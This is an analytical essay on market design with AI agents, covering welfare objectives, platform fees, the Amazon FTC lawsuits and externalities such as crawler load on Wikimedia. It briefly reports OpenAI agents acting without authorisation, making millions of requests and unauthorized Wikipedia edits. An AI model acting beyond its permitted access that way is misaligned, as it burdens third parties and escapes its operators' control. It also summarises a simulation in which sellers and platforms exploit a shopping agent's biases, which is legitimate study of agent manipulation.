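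A points system avoids the circle but fails the fourth condition. If a first place earns two points and a second place one, all three rules tie on three points. Suppose Vera then moves the auction just below the lottery. The lottery rises to four points while first-come stays at three, so the group ranks the lottery above first-come even though nobody has changed their mind about those two.

Arrow's theorem rules out a general method that uses only rankings, but not good decisions in particular cases. Majority voting produces a consistent ranking if the options lie along a line, such as fees from low to high, and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Deferred acceptance also uses only rankings, but it only has to find one stable matching, not rank every possible matching.

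Amartya Sen thought welfare economics had created much of the difficulty by using too little information. Suppose the designer also knows how much each rule is worth to each person in a year.

| Rule | Hugo | Vera | Kim | Sum | Product | Smallest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | $30 | $10 | $1 | 41 | 300 | 1 |
| Lottery | $12 | $8 | $12 | 32 | 1,152 | 8 |
| First-come | $5 | $14 | $9 | 28 | 630 | 5 |

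These figures fit the same three rankings but no longer produce a circle. The sum favours the auction, and the product and the minimum favour the lottery. But Sen showed in 1970 that the impossibility returns if each person's numbers have their own arbitrary unit and zero. The sum and the minimum avoid it by comparing people's gains, and the product avoids it by using a meaningful zero for each person. A market can therefore have a welfare objective despite Arrow's theorem, but the designer has to find out more than how each person ranks the options.

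### Rights and floors as constraints

Sen also proved that even a small amount of individual liberty can conflict with the principle that a unanimous preference should prevail. Sugden illustrates this with Annie, who would most like to marry Bill, but would rather marry Charlie than stay single. Bill would rather nobody married, but would marry Annie rather than see her marry Charlie. Charlie would like to marry Annie, but thinks it best that she marry Bill. If social rankings must respect each person's freedom to marry or stay single, Annie marrying Charlie ranks above nobody marrying, which ranks above Annie marrying Bill. But all three people prefer Annie marrying Bill to Annie marrying Charlie, so the ranking is circular.

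Sugden and Nozick concluded that rights don't belong in the ranking. Annie's freedom consists in the rule that a marriage happens if and only if both partners choose it. If both men propose and she accepts Bill, nobody has violated anyone's rights, whatever the three of them preferred.

A designer can compromise between having no objective and relying on one alone. She first fixes certain rights and minimum guarantees, such as a rule that no agent may spend money without its principal's approval. She then maximises a single objective among the outcomes these rules allow.

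A constraint of this kind is different from a large weight in a sum, though the two can lead to the same choice. In the earlier hotel example, allocation A gives Hugo, Vera and Kim gains of $60, $30 and $2, B gives them $40, $28 and $12, and C gives them $20, $18 and $16. If the designer requires that Kim gain at least $12, she rules out A and chooses B, which has a larger sum than C. She could instead multiply Kim's gain by a weight w before adding up. The totals are then 90 + 2w for A, 68 + 12w for B and 38 + 16w for C. B has the largest total if w is between 2.2 and 7.5, so a weight of 3 leads to the same choice as a floor of $12.

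If Hugo's gain under A rises to $100, the floor still leads to B, but a weight of 3 leads to A, by 136 to 104, and Kim is back to $2. A weight of 7 would lead to B again. But if Hugo's gain under A reaches $120, no weight leads to B. Any weight below 8 leads to A, and any weight above 8 leads to C, which takes another $30 from Hugo and Vera to help Kim after she has already reached the floor. The weight sets a rate of exchange between Kim's dollars and everyone else's, whereas under the floor no gain to the others can justify leaving her below $12, and she gets no special priority above it.

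That rigidity has drawbacks. The floor would block A even if Hugo stood to gain $120,000, and a floor of $20 would rule out all three allocations, leaving the designer with none to choose. Cash payments make floors much easier to meet. Under A, for example, Hugo could pay Kim $10. Hayek himself accepted a floor of roughly this kind. He saw no conflict between a free society and a guaranteed minimum income, as long as the government provided it outside the market and didn't fix what people earn within it.

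### Putting the objective to a vote

Somebody has to choose the floors and the objective. The operator is the obvious candidate, but it also has its own revenue to consider. One alternative is to ask the people affected. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) did this in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* by training an AI system to design a rule that people would vote for.

The experiment used an investment game for four players. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three received equal amounts, between 2 and 10 coins each. Each player decided how many coins to put into a common fund, which grew by 60% before a redistribution rule divided it among them. If the rule divides the fund equally, a player gets back only 0.4 coins for each coin they contribute, so everyone is tempted to contribute nothing and still take a share of what the others put in.

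The researchers first trained neural networks to imitate human players, then trained another network to find the rule that would win the most votes from the imitations. Finally, new groups of people played ten rounds under this rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted for the one they wanted to play again for money.

| Rival rule | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Everyone gets an equal share | 66.2% |
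| Each player gets 1.6 times their own contribution | 60.8% |
| Payment according to the fraction of one's coins contributed | 54.5% |
| A rule trained on simulated players who maximise their own earnings | 57.2% |
| Human referees trained for about an hour | 62.4% |

The AI's winning rule mostly paid people according to the fraction of their coins they contributed, which favoured those who started with less, but it gave almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. When the starting amounts were most unequal, its closest rival did about as well, and the AI's rule got 47.4% of the votes.

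The experiment shows that an AI system can design a popular rule for a small game, but not that popularity is the right objective. Votes don't record how much people care, so three players who each gain one coin can outvote a fourth who loses ten. In this game, the richest player had some protection because the others needed her contributions. When the rule trained on simulated self-interested players paid her very little, she soon stopped contributing and everyone did worse. A minority whose contributions nobody needs would lack that protection.

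Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger that the majority will favour itself, and suggest adding something to the training objective to correct for this, much as the law protects minorities. But legal protections usually work as constraints, while a large enough gain to the majority can outweigh an extra term in the objective.

Majority approval is also a proxy. In training, the simulated players voted according to how much each rule paid them relative to their starting coins, so the AI was maximising predicted votes. Votes stood in for people's judgement of the rules, and that judgement stood in for what was good for them. These substitutions were reasonable in a game played for a few pounds, but would be much less safe in a market where people vote on rules whose effects they can't see.

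*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews the use of similar methods to design auctions and taxes. *Democratic governance through DAO-based deliberation and voting for inclusive decision making* says there is less experience with involving the affected people directly. One of its examples is WeBuildAI, a project in which the people affected helped design a system for transporting donated food.

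### Mediating the choice of agents

Madmon and Tennenholtz argue in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (2026) for coordinating earlier, when people choose their agents. How well an agent does depends on which agents it meets, so choosing one is itself a strategic game. They propose a mediator who influences this game through bans, payments, recommendations or information.

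In the main example, two parties use agents to negotiate a contract. Each can pay for a better model, and the second party can also buy a tool that supplies market prices. Both choose the cheap model, the second buys the tool, and each gets a payoff of 3.90. The tool costs 0.91 and increases the contract's value by only 0.24, but the second party still gains from buying it because it also shifts about eight percentage points of that value to them. If the mediator bans the tool, the first party's payoff rises to 4.62, the second's falls to 3.85, and the total rises from 7.80 to 8.47.

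The ban therefore increases the sum and the product but reduces the smallest payoff from 3.90 to 3.85, so a mediator still needs an objective to decide whether it is an improvement. She could avoid this question by having the first party pay the second slightly more than 0.05, which would leave both better off. A fee slightly above 0.05 would also stop the second party from buying the tool. Madmon and Tennenholtz treat a ban as the extreme case of such a fee, but a modest fee has the advantage that someone who gains more from the tool can still buy it.

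Sometimes coordination needs no such judgement. In another of their examples, one party prefers its agents to negotiate in ordinary language and the other prefers a structured format. If both use the same format, the party that prefers it gets 5 and the other gets 3. If they choose differently, each loses 2. If each guesses what the other will do, they may often fail to match. A mediator who flips a coin and recommends one format to both gives each an expected payoff of 4, and neither gains by ignoring the recommendation. Hayek would probably not have objected to such a convention.

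They also test the idea on data from bargaining between 13 language models, where each side picks the model that serves it best given the other's choice. Restricting both sides to Google's Gemini models raises their combined payoff by about 11%, but only if the mediator also excludes Gemini 1.5 Flash. If that model is available, both sides may settle on it and do worse than with no restriction. Recommending particular pairs of models, with vouchers for following the recommendation, raises the combined payoff by about 30%, or about 20% if the vouchers count as a cost.

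These results assume that people choose agents strategically and know roughly what each choice will earn them. Companies that negotiate thousands of contracts may do this. Ordinary shoppers probably don't. Participants in Project Deal barely noticed the difference between a strong agent and a weak one, and many people will use whatever agent comes with their phone. If people don't respond to incentives as the model predicts, vouchers may achieve little, although a ban could still work.

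The mediator also needs accurate payoffs. If the pricing tool increased the contract's value by 1 instead of 0.24, it would be worth more than it costs, and banning it would reduce the total. The bargaining data come from older models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a mediator who relied on those data today might recommend the wrong pair. Even a small error can matter, since the benefit of the Gemini restriction depends on leaving out a single model.

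Finally, the mediator has to aim to benefit the participants. Madmon and Tennenholtz note that a platform that supplies the models is well placed to limit which ones people use. But it would have a commercial reason to do so even if the limit made participants worse off. Madmon and Tennenholtz don't claim that every market needs a mediator, and they suggest requiring that nobody lose from mediation, which is a constraint, or penalising large individual losses, which is a weight.

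## What the platform operator maximises

A platform that decides which agents people can use, or what those agents see, also has to earn money from the market. How it charges determines which trades it has reason to encourage.

The shopper would gain $40 from a $90 suitcase and $10 from a $140 one. If the suitcases cost their sellers $70 and $100 to supply, the margins are $20 and $40. The table shows what an operator could collect from each sale.

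| Source of income | $90 case | $140 case | What raises the income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% commission | $9 | $14 | More money spent |
| Fixed fee of $3 per order | $3 | $3 | More orders |
| Subscription | nothing | nothing | More subscribers |
| Advertising | up to $20 | up to $40 | Higher bids from sellers |

The cheaper case is better for the shopper and has the larger total surplus ($60 against $50), but the operator earns more from the more expensive case under either commission or advertising. With a fixed fee per order, the operator earns the same in both cases, though it would earn more if she split one order into two. With a subscription, the operator mainly needs her to renew, so its income depends on her gain only if she can tell how well the agent is doing.

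An operator can also sell the agent itself. If it charges by usage, it earns more from long searches than from short ones. If it charges more for a better model, its income depends on people's fear of having the worse one. In Project Deal, the stronger model was worth roughly $2.50 per item to either side. If an upgrade costs $2 per deal, each side gains by upgrading, whether or not the other does. But if both upgrade, their advantages nearly cancel out, and the operator collects $4.

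### A fee on every trade

Suppose the potential gains per trade are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the operator charges a fee of f per trade and has no costs. Only the fraction 1 − f of trades worth more than f go ahead, so revenue is f(1 − f). Those trades leave the participants with an average of (1 − f)/2 after the fee, so their surplus is (1 − f)²/2.

| Fee | Revenue | Participants' surplus | Total surplus |
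|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.405 | 0.495 |
| 0.25 | 0.188 | 0.281 | 0.469 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.375 |

Revenue peaks at a fee of 1/2. Participants then lose 0.375 in surplus, of which 0.25 goes to the operator and 0.125 is lost because some trades no longer happen. A fee of 0.25 would give the operator three-quarters of its maximum revenue while destroying only a quarter as much surplus. A fee of 0.1 lowers total surplus by 1% but participants' surplus by 19%, so small fees look almost harmless to a designer who maximises total surplus.

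A subscription can remove the waste and still leave participants with less. If everyone expects 20 such trades a year, each expects to gain 10 in total. The operator could charge nothing per trade and almost 10 for the year, twice what it would earn from the best fee per trade. Every worthwhile trade would then happen, but the participants would keep almost nothing. The economist Walter Oi analysed this kind of pricing in 1971, using the example of Disneyland's admission charge. Such pricing works less well when people differ, because a high subscription drives away occasional users.

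*Pricing, Matching, and Bundling* (Ma, 2026) studies how much harm a commission can do when sellers can already reach some buyers directly and can reach all of them by joining a platform. If the commission is at most α, the market achieves at least (1 − α)/(2 − α) of the largest possible gains from trade. With a cap of 30%, this worst-case guarantee is 41%, and even with no commission it would be only 50%. Without a cap, the worst case gets steadily worse as the market grows.

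Ma lists US commissions of 8% to 20% at Amazon and 15% to 30% at the food-delivery firms Uber Eats and DoorDash. When New York and California capped commissions during the pandemic, some platforms moved their fees to customers.

### Charging buyers and sellers differently

In the simple example, it makes no difference which side pays the fee. If the seller pays it, he asks for a higher price, and both parties end up where they would have been if the buyer had paid it. In 2003, the economists Jean-Charles Rochet and Jean Tirole studied platforms where the parties can't undo the split like this. For instance, a shop that charges the same price for cash and cards can't pass its card fee on to the customers who pay by card.

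Suppose a trade is worth between $0 and $1 to each buyer and between $0 and $2 to each seller, again spread evenly, at a price that doesn't respond to fees. The operator charges buyers b and sellers s. A possible trade happens only if it is worth more than the fee to both of them, so the operator's revenue per possible trade is

(b + s)(1 − b)(1 − s/2).

The operator earns the most when buyers pay nothing and sellers pay $1. Half of the possible trades then happen, so it earns 50 cents per possible trade. If it charged each side 50 cents instead, only 37.5% would happen and it would earn 37.5 cents. The operator lets buyers in for free because it can charge sellers to reach each additional buyer. If trades were worth even more to sellers, it might pay buyers to take part. The free purchase protection that Stripe offers could be such a payment.

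So the total fee no longer determines the number of trades. The free-for-buyers version is also better for the participants as a group, who keep 50 cents per possible trade instead of 37.5, although sellers do slightly worse. With no fees at all, the group would keep $1.50. A shopper can't tell from an agent being free whether its operator works for or against her. She does know that the money comes from someone else, and sellers are most likely to want a better position in the list in return for theirs.

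### Selling positions to an agent with biases

*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulates a market in which one shopping agent chooses among six sellers. Their products range in quality from 0.20 to 0.90 and in price from 0.32 to 0.49. Consumer surplus is the quality of the chosen product minus its price.

The platform decides how much weight its ranking gives to quality and how much to sellers' bids, and it controls badges and decoy products. Sellers choose what to bid and how aggressively to word their descriptions. The platform and sellers learn by trial and error over 20,000 rounds. The agent follows a fixed formula with biases towards certain positions, badges and descriptions, based partly on experiments with real models.

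| Who adapts | Consumer surplus | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.303 | |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Both | 0.191 | −37.1% |

The two separate effects add up to a loss of 17.4%, less than half the loss when the platform and the sellers both adapt. Affonso calls this "vertical tacit collusion" because they exploit the same agent without communicating or making any agreement.

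Sellers need the platform's ranking to do this. If the platform ranks by quality, better sellers get the positions where a persuasive description works best, and they also have slightly more margin to spend on one. In a further test, sellers' tactics raised consumer surplus by 7% to 9% when bids made up at most two-thirds of the ranking. When the ranking depended on bids alone, the same tactics reduced it by 69.2%. This suggests a platform can sell some prominence without much harm, though nobody tested bid weights between two-thirds and one.

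There are two reasons to doubt the exact percentages.

The platform earns money only from the winning seller's bid, and sellers bid nothing in the platform-only condition. Its income was therefore zero whatever it did, so the 27% loss may come from arbitrary rankings rather than anything the platform learned. The comparison between different bid weights doesn't have this problem.

The second is that the simulated agent barely responds to prices. Going from the cheapest product to the most expensive lowers a product's score by 0.05, while moving from the middle of the list to the top raises it by 1.30. In the mock shop that Allouah and colleagues built, a price increase of that size would have lowered a product's score with Claude by about 0.69. A more price-sensitive agent would probably be harder to exploit. When Affonso removed the agent's biases, the additional harm from both sides adapting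 together fell from 19.7 percentage points to 0.7.

### When the assistant ranks honestly

An operator's interests can differ from shoppers' even if it never alters the ranking. In *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026) analyse a market with a premium product A, a mid-range product B and a basic product C. A platform hosts two of them and earns commission only on those. Without AI, shoppers compare only the two hosted products and give too much weight to whichever of price and quality stands out.

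An AI assistant looks at all three products, shows each shopper the two that are best for her and leaves the choice to her. The effect depends on what the platform hosts:

- If it hosts A and C, shoppers as a group gain and the platform loses. The assistant introduces B, which is a close rival to both, so both hosted products become cheaper.
- If it hosts A and B, the same happens as long as B competes with C for shoppers who care less about quality.
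- B may instead give up those shoppers and charge more to the rest. A can then raise its price too, and the platform gains. Shoppers as a group usually lose, but they can gain if B is close enough in quality to C. In that case, the benefit to people who move up to A or who can now afford C outweighs the higher prices.

Individual shoppers can end up worse off even when prices fall and the assistant ranks the products correctly. Someone who used to choose A over C may now see A beside B, notice mainly that B is cheaper, and switch to B although A is still better for her.

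An AI agent that makes the choice itself avoids this mistake, but sellers still adjust their prices. We can estimate the size of the effects by putting numbers into the paper's formulas. We set the qualities of A, B and C to 3, 2 and 1, and assume that what shoppers would pay per unit of quality ranges evenly from $0 to $100. Without the agent, shoppers give quality only 80% or 50% of the weight it deserves. The figures are averages per potential shopper, and the platform's commission is a fixed share of hosted sales.

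| Products hosted | Weight on quality without agent | Hosted sales without and with agent | Consumer surplus without and with agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 80% | $52, $34 | $76, $102 |
| A and C | 50% | $32, $34 | $95, $102 |
| A and B | 80% | $34, $38 | $107, $102 |

In the first row, competition from B cuts the price of A from $87 to $58, which helps shoppers and hurts the platform. In the second row, both shoppers and the platform gain. In the third, the price of A rises from $48 to $58 because the agent gives full weight to A's higher quality, and B no longer looks like such a close substitute.

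Guo and colleagues assume that AI is available. But a platform that earns commission on $52 of sales without agents, and on at most $38 with them, would rather keep agents out. This fits Amazon's decision to block Muse, though it doesn't show that revenue was the reason. Amazon also has its own agents. Its Buy for Me feature buys from other merchants' sites at a customer's request, which lets Amazon offer outside products while controlling the agent that finds them.

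### The dispute over Amazon's search results

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, sued Amazon in September 2023. Part of the case concerns the conflict between advertising revenue and useful rankings. According to the complaint, *Federal Trade Commission et al v. Amazon.com Inc* (2023), Amazon's shop once put relevant results first but now fills its pages with paid advertisements.

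Amazon's staff called advertisements with little or no relevance to a search "defects". The FTC claims that Jeff Bezos, then chief executive, told executives to "accept more defects" because the advertisements brought in more money than Amazon lost in sales by making shopping worse (Fortune, 2023, citing the unredacted complaint). The agency also claims that the practice steered shoppers towards more expensive goods, according to Marketing Dive.

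If the allegation is true, Amazon lost money by annoying its customers, but less than it earned from the advertisers. Suppose an irrelevant advertisement earns 30 cents per search and drives away sales that would have brought in 10 cents of commission. Amazon would profit from showing it even if the shopper lost a dollar in wasted time and bad purchases.

Amazon called the lawsuit "wrong on the facts and the law" (quoted in techyes, *Amazon ftc antitrust lawsuit monopoly*). The case also covers Amazon's treatment of sellers who charge less elsewhere, its delivery service and a former pricing tool called Project Nessie. Amazon says the FTC "grossly mischaracterizes" the tool (PYMNTS, *Amazon Fails to Secure Early Victory in California Antitrust Case*). In October 2026, it asked the judge to drop the claims about Nessie and delivery (Riley, 2026, *Amazon Seeks To Nix 'Project Nessie' Claims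 From FTC Suit*). No court has yet ruled on whether the central allegations are true. A judge will hear the case without a jury in Seattle from 29 March 2027 (Rhodes, 2026, *Price Fixing*).

On 31 August 2026, the FTC and 22 states filed a second lawsuit, over what advertisers pay. Amazon described its auctions as second-price auctions, in which the winner pays about as much as the next-highest bid. If the two highest bids are $2.00 and $1.20, the winner should pay roughly $1.20. The FTC alleges that Amazon charged winners their own full bid close to 80% of the time. According to TechSpot's account of the complaint, Amazon did this by setting a higher minimum price for some advertisements after the bidding had ended. Reuters' *Amazon sued by FTC, 22 US states over ad sales practices* (2026) reports that this allegedly cost advertisers $20 billion or more.

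Amazon calls this lawsuit "misguided" and says regulators picked out old internal documents, according to Outlook Business. The states argue that shoppers paid too, because advertisers passed the cost on through higher prices.

### Whether competition protects the shopper

The usual defence of operators is that competition stops them from exploiting people for long. If two identical operators compete in the fee example, each can win all the business by undercutting the other, so the fee falls to what the service costs. Pursuing revenue then also raises welfare. This only works if people can switch easily and see which operator serves them better. It also helps if they use several agents at once.

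Users can install a new agent in minutes, but it won't know their history. This should be a small barrier if they can take their records with them, since two past choices were as useful to Ellis and Huang's agent as written instructions. Shops can create a larger barrier by refusing outside agents. A shopper who dislikes Amazon's agent can't simply send Muse there instead. One seller said of Amazon, "we have nowhere else to go", according to the FTC's first complaint.

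Agents may still weaken the platforms' position by finding sellers directly. Ma expects that platforms would then have to earn money in other ways, such as exclusive contracts that take products off the open market.

Using several agents mainly affects what sellers pay. The economist Mark Armstrong showed in 2006 that when each shopper uses only one platform and sellers join them all, platforms compete hard for shoppers but each has a monopoly over access to its own. Shoppers get free services and sellers pay high fees, some of which they may pass on to shoppers as higher prices. If a shopper uses two agents, a seller who refuses to pay one can still reach her through the other. Using a second agent is easy with software, but most people probably won't bother. Two agents can also share a weakness, as Claude and GPT-4.1 did when both favoured products in the top row.

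Visible quality is the condition that agents are least likely to meet, as the satisfaction ratings in Project Deal suggest. When people can see the fee but not the quality of the ranking, operators have reason to compete on the fee and recover the lost revenue through the ranking. An honest rival could expose this, but Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson showed in 2006 that doing so may not be profitable. Customers who learn about a hidden charge can keep the cheap offer and avoid the charge, so the rival may not win them over.

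For now, users mostly have to rely on what the companies say. When OpenAI added purchases to ChatGPT in September 2025, it said that merchants would pay a fee on completed orders and that the fee would not influence product results. But it also said that its ranking of merchants selling the same product would take into account whether they had enabled its checkout. In January 2026 it announced tests of advertisements in ChatGPT and said they would be labelled and kept separate from answers. The following month, Anthropic said that Claude would not carry advertising. These commitments are quite specific, but shoppers can't check them from their own purchases.

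Outsiders could check some of them by sending the same requests to several agents and publishing how much shoppers would have lost with each. Without such tests, reputation may work slowly even among professionals. Advertisers buy clicks in large numbers and have a strong incentive to watch what they pay, but if the FTC is right, Amazon overcharged them for about eight years.

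## People outside the market and who counts

Competition between operators can at best make a platform serve its users, but trades also affect people who never joined the market. An externality is a harm or benefit to someone who is not party to the trade. If an agent books a flat for a weekend party, the guests and the flat's owner gain, but the noise keeps the family next door awake.

Some losses reach outsiders only through prices. Kyle Barron, Edward Kung and Davide Proserpio found in 2021 that a 1% increase in Airbnb listings raised rents by 0.018% in a typical US ZIP code. At that rate, 10% more listings would add about $3.60 a month to a rent of $2,000. The landlord gains the $3.60 that the tenant loses, so total surplus stays the same. The neighbours' lost sleep does reduce total surplus, because nobody gains what they lose. Economists call the higher rent a pecuniary externality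 and the lost sleep a real one.

Pecuniary losses can still matter. A designer who maximises the product or the minimum will care if tenants are poorer than landlords, and a city council may care if the landlords live elsewhere. When businesses charge well above their costs, the losses also don't cancel out, because a shop that loses a customer loses more than anyone else saves.

### A thousand trades

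Suppose a market offers 1,000 possible trades. The gains to the participants are spread evenly from $0 to $100, and each trade costs some outsider $30.

| Trades that go ahead | Participants' gains | Outsiders' losses | Net welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | $50,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 |
| The 700 worth more than $30 | $45,500 | $21,000 | $24,500 |

The 300 trades that disappear were worth $4,500 to the participants and cost outsiders $9,000. Without those trades, the number of trades is 30% lower and the participants' gains are 9% lower, but net welfare is over a fifth higher. A designer who measured every participant's gain perfectly would still record this improvement as a decline, because her data don't include the outsiders who lose $30 on each trade.

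Agents could make this problem worse by making trade easier. Suppose each trade used to take $30 worth of somebody's time, so only the 700 most valuable trades happened. If agents do the work for free, the other 300 happen too. The participants save a lot of time and net welfare rises, but outsiders lose $9,000 more than before.

### Crawlers and traffic jams

An agent that compares 100 suitcases instead of three may find its user a better one, but the websites it reads have to pay to serve the pages. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, reported that the bandwidth used for downloading images, video and other media from its sites had grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because of programs that collect material for AI models (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025, *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*).

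Bots accounted for about 35% of Wikimedia's page views but at least 65% of its most expensive traffic. Wikimedia keeps copies of popular pages in data centres near its readers, but requests for obscure pages have to go to a main data centre, which costs more. Crawlers request obscure pages more often because they request everything, while people tend to read the same few pages. If the two percentages are comparable, a bot caused roughly three and a half times as much expensive traffic per page view as a person did.

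Some of the harm from crawlers falls on readers. When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people watched a video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan, and some of Wikimedia's connections filled up for about an hour. Its systems can usually absorb such a surge, but crawlers had used up some of the spare capacity.

By March 2026, Wikimedia was blocking or slowing about 25% of all automated requests, up to billions a day, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Quo Vadis, Crawlers?* (2026). In October, Wikimedia reported that OpenAI agents acting without authorisation had made millions of requests. Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026) says this traffic may have contributed to a partial outage of Wikimedia's data query service in May. OpenAI said it was working with Wikimedia to analyse the activity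 (Business Standard, *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May*, 2026).

This evidence shows that automated traffic can burden outsiders, but it doesn't measure how much a shopping agent costs them. The 2025 figures mostly concern crawlers gathering training data, and they are percentages of traffic, not dollars. Wikimedia may also have been able to avoid some of the cost. In the comments on a reprint of the 2025 article, a Wikipedia editor pointed out that Wikimedia had offered no public bulk download of its media files for over a decade, so anyone who wanted all of them had to request them one by one. Mueller replied that crawlers also scrape material that is available in bulk.

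Researchers have estimated the external cost of ride-hailing in dollars. Uber and Lyft left Austin, Texas, in May 2016 after a dispute over driver background checks, so the economist Matthew Tarduno could compare traffic with and without them. In *The Congestion Costs of Uber and Lyft* (2021), he estimated that they had slowed daytime traffic by about 2.3%, at a cost of $33 million to $52 million a year. His rough estimate of what their passengers gained was similar.

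He nevertheless doubted that taxing or restricting the services would bring large net benefits. Restrictions also make passengers worse off, and those who drive themselves instead still take up space on the road. Ride-hailing may do more harm in denser cities. Gregory Erhardt and colleagues (2019) found that weekday traffic delays in San Francisco rose by 62% between 2010 and 2016. Using a model, they estimated that delays would have risen by only 22% without ride-hailing.

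### Charging for the harm

In 1920, Pigou proposed taxing an activity by the amount of harm it does to others. A fee of $30 per trade would stop the 300 of the 1,000 possible trades that are worth less than that. The participants would keep $24,500 after paying, and the fee would raise $21,000, exactly enough to compensate the outsiders. To set the fee, the designer needs to know how much a trade harms everyone else, but not what it is worth to the people making it.

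Even a rough estimate of the harm can be useful. A fee of $10 or $50 would produce net welfare of $22,500, compared with $20,000 without a fee. An operator with no costs that wanted only to maximize revenue would also charge $50. This would happen to leave the world better off than charging no fee, but the operator would keep $25,000 while outsiders lost $15,000.

Setting the right fee is harder when the harm varies between requests. A request for a popular Wikipedia page costs very little to serve, while one for an obscure page during a surge costs much more. A single fee for every page would discourage some harmless requests and permit some harmful ones.

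The designer must also know whom to charge. Wikimedia sells high-volume access through Wikimedia Enterprise, and Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales says donors shouldn't have to subsidise AI companies (Daily Dot's *It's really not fair*). But many crawlers pretend to be ordinary browsers or send their requests through people's home internet connections, so a fee would fall mainly on honest companies. To encourage honesty, the Wikimedia Foundation gives higher limits to users who identify themselves more reliably.

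### Whether agents could bargain for outsiders

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that the people affected could sometimes solve the problem themselves. Suppose a trade is worth $20 to the participants and costs a neighbour $30. If the neighbour has the right to block it, the participants can't offer her enough to allow it. If they have the right to trade, she can pay them $25 not to. The trade doesn't happen in either case, so the right affects only whether she has to pay to stop it.

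Coase's result requires clear rights and cheap bargaining. He also stressed that both sides contribute to the problem. For example, crawlers burden Wikimedia, but offering a bulk download might reduce the burden at a lower cost than blocking them. If the two sides could negotiate, they would have a reason to find out whether it does.

Agents might make such negotiations much easier. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a system in which authors' agents would find people who want to use their work, agree on a price and enforce the terms. Content is private by default, so a user has to deal with the author's agent to get access. The paper also warns of new market failures. The neighbour is in a weaker position than the author because a guest doesn't need her permission to make noise.

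Contracts that are easy to make also don't necessarily protect people who haven't signed them. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) introduces a test of whether self-interested AI agents can cooperate through contracts they negotiate themselves. Such contracts should benefit the parties, but they can do so by harming someone else.

The difficulty grows with the number of outsiders. Suppose the $30 harm is spread over 3,000 people who each lose one cent. Without agents, none of them would bother to negotiate. Agents could collect 0.7 cents from each and offer the participants $21 to give up their $20 trade. But anyone who refuses to contribute saves 0.7 cents and still benefits if the others pay. If every agent refuses for this reason, there is no money to offer the participants and the trade goes ahead.

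Giving each of the 3,000 a veto creates the opposite problem. If a trade is worth $50, the participants could pay everyone a cent and still gain $20. But once 2,999 people have accepted, the last one could demand just over $20 for her consent. If several people hold out for that much, a worthwhile trade fails.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) makes a similar argument about companies that replace workers, leaving one another with fewer customers. Each company does better by automating no matter what the others do, so an agreement to limit automation would fail even if negotiating it cost nothing. Software that enforces contracts could stop companies from breaking a signed agreement, but it wouldn't give them a reason to sign.

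Paying people not to make harmful trades also exposes outsiders to extortion, because someone with no interest in a harmful trade can threaten to make it just to be paid. An agent could produce thousands of such threats a day.

Many of these problems are easier to handle if one organisation negotiates for a large group. A city could charge for congestion on behalf of its residents, and Wikimedia already negotiates with companies that use its content. But a representative may not speak for everyone affected. A payment that covers Wikimedia's server costs, for example, doesn't compensate the volunteers who wrote the articles. *Mining the commons* (Khattar and Kostakis, 2026) accepts that Wikimedia's paid deals with Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and others can look like overdue cost recovery, but argues for a settlement that involves more of the people with a stake in Wikipedia.

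People with no agent would do worst if the market treated silence as consent. They might never hear about a proposed trade, and those with little money couldn't pay to prevent it. A designer can protect them by giving them a right to compensation without requiring them to claim it. The market could collect a standard fee for each harmful trade and pay it to them, or to a public body that acts for them. This approach is closer to Pigou's remedy than to Coase's.

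### Who has standing

The designer has to decide whose losses count before she sets a fee or appoints a representative. In cost-benefit analysis, people have standing if their gains and losses count. Suppose the $30 harm from each trade consists of $10 to local people who don't use the market, $10 to people in another country and $10 to people not yet born. The designer allows only trades worth more than the harm she counts.

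| Whose losses count | Trades allowed | Net welfare as she counts it | Net welfare counting everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants only | 1,000 | $50,000 | $20,000 |
| Local non-users too | 900 | $40,500 | $22,500 |
| People abroad too | 800 | $32,000 | $24,000 |
| Future people too | 700 | $24,500 | $24,500 |

A designer who leaves out people harmed by the market can report higher welfare than one who counts them, while achieving less for everyone affected. The reported welfare of two markets is therefore comparable only if both count the same people.

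Counting local non-users is easy to justify, since a neighbour's lost sleep matters as much as a guest's. Counting people who live elsewhere is more contentious, because a local government is accountable to its own residents and may have no way to collect money from anyone else.

### Payments to a distant model supplier

*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) shows how much can depend on where the designer draws the border. In its model of a local economy, each firm either keeps a full team that uses AI or replaces some of the team with AI. Workers spend part of their wages locally, which brings other firms customers. A firm that replaces workers spends less on wages and pays a distant supplier each time it uses the AI.

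A firm that automates ignores the customers other firms lose when it pays less in wages. If many firms automate, the local market may become too small to support the remaining teams, making automation the best choice for them too. This loss works through the market but doesn't cancel out, because firms earn more from an additional customer than it costs to serve her.

In the paper's central illustration, which assumes fixed wages, firms keep their teams if automation would replace less than about 36% of each team, and they automate if it would replace more than about 39%. Between those levels, either outcome can sustain itself, and keeping the teams is better for the local economy. This range shrinks if wages fall as firms automate. The percentages are not estimates for a real city.

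The remedy is a Pigouvian subsidy for keeping a team, equal to the benefit the team brings to customers and other firms. If every firm has already automated, the subsidy may not be enough, because the first firm to rebuild its team would still lose money. Banerjee and Wang therefore add a temporary subsidy that lasts until enough firms have switched back.

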